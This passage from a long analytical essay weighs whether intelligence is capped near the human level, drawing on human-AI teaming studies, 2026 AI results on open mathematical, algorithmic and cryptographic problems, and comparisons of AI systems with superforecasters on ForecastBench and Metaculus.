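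The essay claims that a single human is hardly more intelligent than a single chimpanzee and differs mainly in having a strong instinct to imitate. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of evolution, in which culture favoured larger brains and a longer childhood for learning. A brain that can learn mathematics from a teacher has an ability that a chimpanzee's brain lacks.

The more moderate claim that culture explains most of the growth in human power since the Stone Age is much better supported. Human brains have changed little in 10,000 years, while human achievements have grown enormously. People at the start of that period therefore achieved far less than their brains were capable of, which makes the best performance of any one era poor evidence of a ceiling. Even the "single person" baseline includes other people's work, since a physicist working alone uses centuries of earlier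 results.

*Limits to Learning* argues that AI faces the same constraint as people, because no amount of intelligence can replace knowledge that comes only from trial and error. A Go program can generate unlimited practice games by playing itself, but most tasks don't allow unlimited practice. The essay presents readers with a hypothetical choice between an IQ of 200 and early access to every research paper of the next 50 years.

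Genewein and colleagues expect culture to give machines an advantage, because AI systems that share experience directly could develop their culture much faster than people can through speech and writing. If 10,000 copies of an AI system each worked for one day and pooled everything they learned, the group would gain about 27 years of experience.

The benefit of running many copies of an AI depends on whether their trials can run at the same time. Ten thousand copies can try 10,000 repairs to a faulty program in a day, but they can't find out in a day how a drug affects patients after ten years. If they all make the same mistakes, they will also learn less than 27 years' worth from their 10,000 days of combined work. So the cultural explanation supports a large advantage for AI where experiments are quick and cheap, and a much smaller one where results take a long time.

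### What people add to a strong machine

In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, used three computers to win an online chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. The field included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs then became much stronger, and by 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that the human in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

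*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) distinguishes two ways a team of a person and an AI can succeed. Augmentation means that the person does better with the AI than without it. Synergy means that the team also does better than the AI alone, and only this shows that the person contributes something the AI lacks.

In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared human-AI teams with people working alone and with the better of the two partners working alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams beat people by 0.64 standard deviations on average but fell 0.23 short of the better partner. Teams did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes one case in which people were right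 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent.

People who always followed the stronger AI would have matched it, so these losses come from people overruling it at the wrong times. In another study, radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same scans. People using machines can therefore perform worse than the machines alone, although they never would if they used the machines perfectly.

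A weaker judge can still improve on a stronger one if their mistakes differ enough. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's error, *b* the typical size of the person's and *r* the correlation between the two. If neither errs consistently in one direction, mixing in some of the person's estimate helps only when

*r* < *a*/*b*.

Suppose the AI's estimates have a typical error of 1 and the person's have a typical error of 2. If their errors are unrelated, giving the AI's estimate four times the weight of the person's reduces the typical error to 0.89. A simple average raises it to 1.12, because it gives the person too much weight. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5 or more, no mixture of the two estimates is more accurate than the AI's alone. So a person can improve on a strong machine only if they have some independent information and the team knows how much weight to give their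 estimate.

### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared people and AI at predicting which of 30 American technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still raising money, so no model could have seen the outcomes in training. The people and the models all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words.

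Each AI model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with business-school training ranked all the projects on camera, without AI or search engines. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average result of guessing.

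| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual order |
|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best model and another strong model combined | 0.77 |

Combining the best investor's judgement with the best model's lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which a human with the final say makes a stronger machine's decisions worse.

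The result is weaker evidence against human-machine teams than it looks. The researchers merged the rankings afterwards by simple rules, so the investor never saw the model's reasoning and could not choose when to defer. As the example of the two judges shows, simple averaging can make the combined judgment worse even when the weaker judge knows something useful. The sample of thirty projects is also small. The model's lead over the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers identified the best of about 20 models only after they knew the outcomes.

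The managers did much better on another measure. Their five favourite projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's favourites. Several models scored between 83 and 89 per cent, so the managers were about as good as those models at finding the big successes. But one project raised more than a third of all the money, so this measure depends heavily on a few choices.

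Because everyone received the same summary, the study also left out work people might do before and after a forecast, such as interviewing the founders or helping the venture succeed. The study shows that a model can judge a fixed set of facts better than these people did, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about people who can also decide which facts to collect.

### Baselines that a test can use

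The claim that people are near the ceiling is testable when the baseline specifies who the people are, what tools they have and how long they may take. If a machine then does much better, those people were not near the ceiling. If it does no better, the ceiling may be close, or the machine may not be good enough.

The claim that hard problems cap intelligence near the human level becomes true by definition if people can use any machine and always use it perfectly, because the machine's best score then counts as theirs. Deutsch's baseline, which allows people unlimited time and memory, has a similar effect on claims about understanding, because the time people actually need can't count against them, however long it is.

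Genewein and colleagues mention a definition that makes the claim about AI-assisted people measurable. A system would count as superintelligent if it performed virtually as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They prefer their own definition, partly because this one could set a much higher bar, but it is the right test for teams. If people add nothing to a machine's results, those results don't show that people are near the ceiling, even if we call them human achievements.

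Nobody will assemble 20,000 experts and limit them to 2010 technology for a decade, so the DeepMind baseline can only be tested indirectly. The closest substitutes are problems that whole research fields have failed to solve. Protein structure prediction was one such problem, but AlphaFold 2 relied on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Long-standing mathematics problems that many capable people have tried to solve are a better test, because solving them requires no new measurements.

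## Evidence from mathematics and algorithms

When experts have failed to solve a problem for decades, either nobody can solve it or people have missed the solution. Failure is consistent with both explanations, however long it lasts, but finding a solution would show that it was possible to do better than people had done.

AI systems solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems in 2026, and these results directly test the argument from hardness. Finding a proof of limited length is a problem in NP, because a computer can quickly check a fully written-out proof but may have to search an enormous number of candidates to find one. If hard searches kept every agent near the human level, that limit should show in mathematics. The results are much less informative about unpredictability, since a mathematical problem has no missing facts to collect.

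### Famous problems that AI solved

Bernhard Riemann put forward his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is off by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

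On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

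In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge thought of combining two methods that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. So together they did better than Alpöge could have alone, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found the starting point without him.

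The proof is about 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 19 months. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively.

People may also have been closer to a proof than the result suggests. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes a rival draft of about 900 pages that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. He says it still has many problems. If someone repairs it, Claude's advantage over people in this case will have been mostly speed.

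In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. For example, four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős thought that, for large numbers of points, the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than he thought, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

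The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is the clearest case of an answer that is hard to find but easy to check. It concerns rules that turn, say, three numbers into three others by adding and multiplying. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks a small volume around each point. The conjecture was that if this amount is the same everywhere and is not zero, the rule never sends two different points to the same place, so the result always determines the starting point.

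In July 2026 Alpöge used an Anthropic model called Fable to find a rule in three dimensions that disproves the conjecture. To check it, one calculates the determinant by ordinary algebra and confirms that the rule gives the same result for different points. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that mathematicians had verified the example by the next morning.

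Finding such a rule by trying every possibility would be hopeless. Three polynomials of degree seven, for example, have 360 coefficients in total, which gives more than 10¹⁷¹ combinations even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* adds that a counterexample is a smaller achievement than a proof would have been, and that the conjecture could still be true in two dimensions.

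In December 2026 another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that there are no exotic spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary sphere if one may bend and stretch it continuously, but not if every step must also be smooth. Mathematicians had known of examples in seven dimensions since 1956, but nobody knew whether any existed in four. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the model constructed some, with a Lean proof of the main result.

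A problem can also stay open for decades when the best known solution can hardly be improved. In the minimum spanning tree problem, the goal is to connect a group of towns with the cheapest possible set of cables. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found a method whose number of steps is proportional to the number of possible cables, times a factor that never exceeds about four on any network anyone could build. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song removed that factor with a method whose main ideas, they wrote, came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

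Any method has to look at every possible cable at least once, so the new method is as fast as possible, apart from a constant factor. It answers an old question, but earlier methods were already so close to this limit that it barely changes how long the task takes in practice.

### Beliefs about hardness that proved false

The argument from hardness relies on beliefs about which problems have no fast method, and in October 2026 AI systems refuted several of those beliefs. In *Our Three Body Problem* (2014), the computer scientist Richard Lipton wrote that 3SUM, the search for three numbers that add up to zero, had been open for 40 years and might stay open for another 40. Twelve years later, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps instead of *n*². For all-pairs shortest paths, the problem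 of finding the shortest route between every pair of places in a network, the paper reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.9995. Claude discovered the central algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it.

The improvement is tiny at any realistic size. If one ignores constant factors, the old 3SUM method takes *n*^0.0008 times as many steps as the new one. For a billion numbers, that is

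(10⁹)^0.0008 ≈ 1.017,

so the new method saves about 1.6 per cent. It would halve the work only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers. For shortest paths between a billion places, the saving is about 1 per cent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe the constant factors as enormous, so the old methods are almost certainly still faster on any real input. Claude refuted the belief that nobody could improve on these exponents, but 3SUM is as difficult in practice as it was before.

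The refutation also shows that there was less evidence for hardness than there had seemed to be. Researchers had spent years proving that a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for another, and they usually read such a link as evidence that a problem was hard. Because of these links, the new algorithm gave faster methods for dozens of other problems at once. Much of those problems' long resistance had come from one shared obstacle, so it shouldn't be counted as separate evidence for each problem.

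Alman and Vassilevska Williams thought that 3-SAT and its relatives might need different techniques. Three weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced separate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured lower limit on the time 3-SAT requires. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, said he felt vindicated, while Russell Impagliazzo, who had helped propose it, wished that a human had found the answer and could explain the reasoning.

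The new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. For *n* switches they take roughly 2 to the power *n*/*f* steps, where *f* grows with *n*, but extremely slowly. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat the methods people already use in practice.

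Some consequences are still important in theory. One concerns cluster editing, the task of adding or removing as few links as possible so that a network splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to one another. Researchers had ruled out a certain kind of fast method for this task, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that such a method exists. Other problems have not become easier. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several to which nobody knows how to apply the new algorithms, mostly because every part of the solution has to connect to the rest.

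*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the hundreds or thousands of published results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and proposes a weaker replacement, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, which dates from 1990, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows like 2^(*n*^0.99), even if 0.99 is replaced by any other fixed number below 1. The new algorithms are slower than that, so they don't contradict it. If it is true, 3-SAT still requires nearly exponential time, and a computer a thousand times faster can still handle only slightly larger worst cases.

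### Weaknesses in codes

Cryptography was the best practical evidence for the argument from hardness, and AI systems have now weakened part of that evidence. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that Claude had found on codes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers designed these codes to resist quantum computers, which could break many older codes. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice codes.

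The attack takes quasi-polynomial time, which is between polynomial and exponential. For a problem of size 1,000, for example, a method that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps would need about 10³⁰ steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 10³⁰¹. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the new US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to move to these standards. The US standards agency also said it remained confident in them.

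On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet today. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said in their joint statement that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

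Some codes were therefore weaker than years of failed attacks by human experts had suggested. Code-breakers still had room to improve, even on problems that opponents had designed to be hard. But the main standards survived, so the results do not show that a capable enough attacker can break any code. Defenders can also use AI, and three of Anthropic's four lattice papers help them.

### Why people had missed the answers

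Some of these problems had gone unsolved because few people had tried the right approach. Live in the Future quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who said that most human effort on the unit distance problem went into proving Erdős right, with little serious work on proving him wrong. The site's rough guess is that 200 to 300 researchers work regularly on such problems and that perhaps 20 to 30 of them were open to attempting a disproof. An 80-year record of failure is weak evidence of a cap on intelligence if so few people were looking for the answer that turned out to be correct.

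The 3SUM result had a different obstacle. The algorithm turns the problem into one about a large table of numbers, of which only a few entries matter. In 1982, Don Coppersmith published a fast way to fill in the whole table, using a formula that Arnold Schönhage had found a year earlier. Coppersmith's method splits the calculation into many small steps, and Claude's idea was to carry out only those that contribute to the entries that matter. This saves work because many of those entries share steps.

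Schönhage's formula and Coppersmith's method were more than 40 years old, and other researchers had worked out how to turn 3SUM into a problem of this kind from 2010 onwards. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Claude had been asked to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and came across the algorithm while doing so. The session produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) with no human input. That is roughly 12 million words, which would take a person about 16 years to write at 2,000 words a day.

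The amount of work cannot be the whole explanation, since specialists had together spent far more than 16 years on 3SUM. But their work was spread over many people, none of whom could hold all of it in mind. An agent that knows the old literature and can patiently try one variation after another has an advantage that has little to do with how hard 3SUM is.

The same seems true of an OpenAI model's October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that the proof relied on many things people had "toyed with" but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used something completely different.

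The abstraction barrier is the idea that systems trained on human writing cannot go beyond human concepts. The Riemann proof would be stronger evidence against it if the proof contained new basic concepts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a proof seemed to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. Alpöge says the proof descends from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, which suggests a new connection more than a new type of mathematics. Until mathematicians understand the proof, it is only weak evidence against the barrier.

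### The problems that AI did not solve

A list of successes can make AI look more capable than it is, because failed attempts seldom make the news. One batch of results can be compared with the number of problems attempted. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error.

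The model did not solve the other 91 per cent at the first attempt, but it received most of the problems in a single prompt, so the result does not establish its ceiling. If it had an independent 9.3 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, ten attempts at each would solve about 62 per cent of them. If it could instead solve a fixed 9.3 per cent and had no chance on the rest, further attempts would add nothing. One attempt per problem cannot distinguish these cases, and even the second would be a limit on that model only.

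Some of the remaining problems may have no solution of the kind sought by the people who posed them, and others may have only proofs too long for anyone to find. Nobody can tell these from the easier problems in advance. Before May 2026, the unit distance problem would have looked as hopeless as many problems that are still open.

The 9 per cent also doesn't mean that the model was worse than people, because these were open problems that people had not yet solved. A fair comparison would give mathematicians the same 4,000 problems and the same amount of time.

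Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that one could ask of earlier results whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. This objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis. People had named it in advance as the test of a very capable system, and a week before the result, forecasters still didn't expect a proof until around 2035.

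A fixed test also avoids selection. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best AI model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

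That rise took 14 months, with no sign of a plateau at the level of a single expert. But mathematicians wrote the problems and know the answers, so even a perfect score would show only that a machine can solve problems that some expert has already solved. Evidence that AI can go beyond the whole profession has to come from the open problems.

### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026, nobody has settled whether P equals NP, and two leading complexity theorists disagree about how close an answer is. In a blog post on 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away. A week later, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow repeated his long-standing view that P and NP differ but that he will not live to see a proof "by man or machine".

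Fortnow's example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. In a network of three billion people, there are more than 10²²²⁸ groups of that size, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. To prove P ≠ NP, a mathematician would have to show that every possible fast method fails, including every neural network of reasonable size. Fortnow thinks researchers have no good approach to this and do not understand computation well enough to find one. He says that having language models work on the proof is like asking many cavemen to get to the moon together.

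Technical results support Aaronson's caution. Researchers have shown that several standard techniques cannot settle the question on their own, and he helped identify one such barrier in 2008. A proof would need ideas that avoid all of these barriers.

One reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people would not find a proof in several hundred years. The reader cited Johannes Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. It must once have seemed impossible to rule out every denser arrangement, but mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's time.

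Fortnow's own experience supports the reader's view. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs, and he admits he failed to imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself. AI has begun to prove limits on computation as well as find faster methods. One such result was the separation of VP from VNP. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* describes another, a proof of a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis that closes off one route to faster quantum computing. These results make a proof of P ≠ NP more plausible, but neither shows how to get around the known barriers, so there is little basis for predicting when one might come.

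Even a proof that P differs from NP would not show that intelligence is capped near the human level. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. He asks what a fast method for NP problems would let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot already do by other means. The proof would establish a limit on every computer, including any AI system, but an AI system that found it would have solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 50 years.

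## Forecasting world events

Forecasting tests the argument from unpredictability better than mathematics does, because many of the facts that will decide an event such as an election are unavailable when the forecast is made. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people. This could mean that both have reached a ceiling on forecasting accuracy, or that AI is in the process of overtaking people.

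### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

The main test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected because their past probability forecasts were unusually accurate. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, for example whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics.

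Most of the strongest AI entrants are language models inside a program that takes them through a research process. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe two of them in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The AI company xAI gave its model web search and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts. Cassi, a British start-up, split each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news and combined the forecasts of several models. Such systems are fast. In a trial described in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one took five minutes to estimate a 7 per cent chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040.

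Thirty-nine superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024, and the latest AI systems have answered entirely different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it takes the forecast's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that on the 57 settled market questions from their round, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.0173. An AI system that beats the market by the same amount on other questions gets the same score.

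This comparison is fair only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. Dominus found that doing so is generally easier when the market's forecast is less certain. However, correcting for the mix of questions the superforecasters faced changed their score by only 0.0006.

### From a gap to likely parity

*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025) reported an AI system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench. But the comparison used questions whose outcomes were already known, and a web search can reveal those outcomes.

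On questions that were still open, the superforecasters kept a clear lead. The best AI entry in October 2025, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.102, 0.017 worse than theirs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released a year earlier, scored 0.117, so AI had improved by 0.015 in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from January 2026 to November 2027.

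In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, Cassi's, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures do not prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, because the tests could easily miss a small difference.

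Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 AI submissions ranked above them. The Forecasting Research Institute still judged the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

Preliminary rankings can change quickly. In March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, but only one still did in April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The change was larger on market questions, where the superforecasters led the nearest AI system by about 0.020 Brier points in April, and Cassi's system led them by about 0.005 in August.

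### Contests with current human forecasters

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting tournament, for the first time. Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also took second and fifth places among hundreds of entrants, and humans took third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data.

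The Cup is open to anyone, but the best human forecasters might not enter, so AI wins there cannot show that AI is better than they are. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to "exhibition results".

Another contest is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, because the people in it work as a team. Metaculus recruits ten "Pros" with excellent records on its platform and gives them three days for each question. They can see and discuss one another's forecasts. Their opponents are the ten AI systems, or bots, that did best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, then combines each side's forecasts into one.

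If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability the bots gave the event and *h* is the probability the humans gave it. If the bots said 0.63 and the humans 0.70, the bots score about −10.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
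| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20.03 means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 18 per cent lower than the Pros did, on average. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.3 per cent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for that difference. In individual rankings, four of the ten Pros still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

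AI has not shown a clear lead over the best human teams, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. *AI and Its Consequences* had given a 60 per cent chance that the prediction would fail by the end of November 2026. The prediction would have failed if AI had beaten superforecasters working without AI, or had achieved a lower Brier score than a platform such as Polymarket on representative questions. AI has not clearly done the first, and whether it has done the second depends on how one interprets ForecastBench's market scores.

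### An old human baseline

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding of parity. It objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with superforecasters' performance in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives. Randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment also doubts that some market questions require much judgement, since sports databases or climate records can settle them.

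Repeated entries also favour AI. One respondent to a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this dispute, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its own comparison becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. Until those are available, the contest between bots and Pros is the best check, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. They finished nearly level, so the age of the baseline probably does not fully explain the result. However, Good Judgment stresses in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the Pros are not superforecasters. The company says it has invited the leading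 AI laboratories to a proper contest and received no response.

### How much comes from the market price

A second objection is that AI systems may get much of their accuracy from other forecasters. On market questions, ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. That price reflects the judgement of many people, so copying it earns a good score. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

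Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of the 527 would look skilled by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.0220 and 0.0173 respectively. Without the correction, both results would be significant by the usual test. Dominus considers it fair to omit the correction for these two, because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

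The test is a little harsher than it sounds because it compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, not the older price that entrants saw. The newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 on 3,175 questions, compared with 0.0843 for the older one. A forecaster could therefore improve on the price it saw and still fail to beat the market.

Even so, simple AI systems clearly depend on the market price. ForecastBench converts scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 50. Its own basic models score 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by just repeating the price. Stronger systems use prices too. When a forecast from the October 2025 version of Cassi's system differed sharply from the market price, a model reviewed it. This step improved the system's Brier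 score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap between AI and superforecasters at the time.

Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much combining a forecast with the market price improves on the price alone. Adding a superforecaster's estimate raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9 per cent on average, and adding a standard language model's raised it by about 0.1 per cent. The models' contribution did not grow between 2024 and 2026. However, the human figure comes from a single round, and systems that do their own research did somewhat better than the standard models.

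Copying market prices weakens the evidence both for AI's skill and for a ceiling on prediction. If many systems start from the same market price and adjust it slightly, their scores will be close to the market's and to each other's, wherever the limit of prediction lies.

### Why equal scores do not reveal the ceiling

An AI system that improves steadily must at some point be level with people. If a test could detect only differences above 0.01 Brier points, a system that gained 0.015 points a year would look level with people for about 16 months, as it went from 0.01 behind them to 0.01 ahead. A few months of parity are therefore unsurprising whether or not there is a ceiling nearby.

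One might hope to find the ceiling by looking at what the scores consist of. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. For group *k*, let *w*ₖ be its share of all forecasts, *f*ₖ the stated probability and *o*ₖ the share of its events that happened. If *o* is the share that happened overall, then

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

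The first sum measures calibration error, which is zero if events happen as often as forecast, for instance 70 per cent of the time when given a 70 per cent chance. The second measures resolution, which is how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. More resolution lowers the score. The last part, which Murphy called uncertainty, depends only on the events.

Suppose a forecaster gives 50 events a probability of 0.7, and 30 of them happen. The forecaster gives another 50 events a probability of 0.2, and 10 of them happen. Of the 100 events, 40 happen, so the uncertainty part is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The calibration error is 0.005 and the resolution is 0.04, so the score is 0.005 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.205.

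Murphy's uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knows only what share of the events will happen, say 40 per cent, and gives every event that probability. Irreducible error is what remains after subtracting from that score the greatest resolution that obtainable information allows. Forecasters' scores show only the resolution they have reached, which may be lower than that maximum.

In the example, forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.7 would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.20. If each event in the first group really had a 60 per cent chance, and each in the second a 20 per cent chance, nobody could do better. But if an unread public record showed how every event in the first group would turn out, someone who read it could score 0.08. The forecasters' scores would be the same in both cases.

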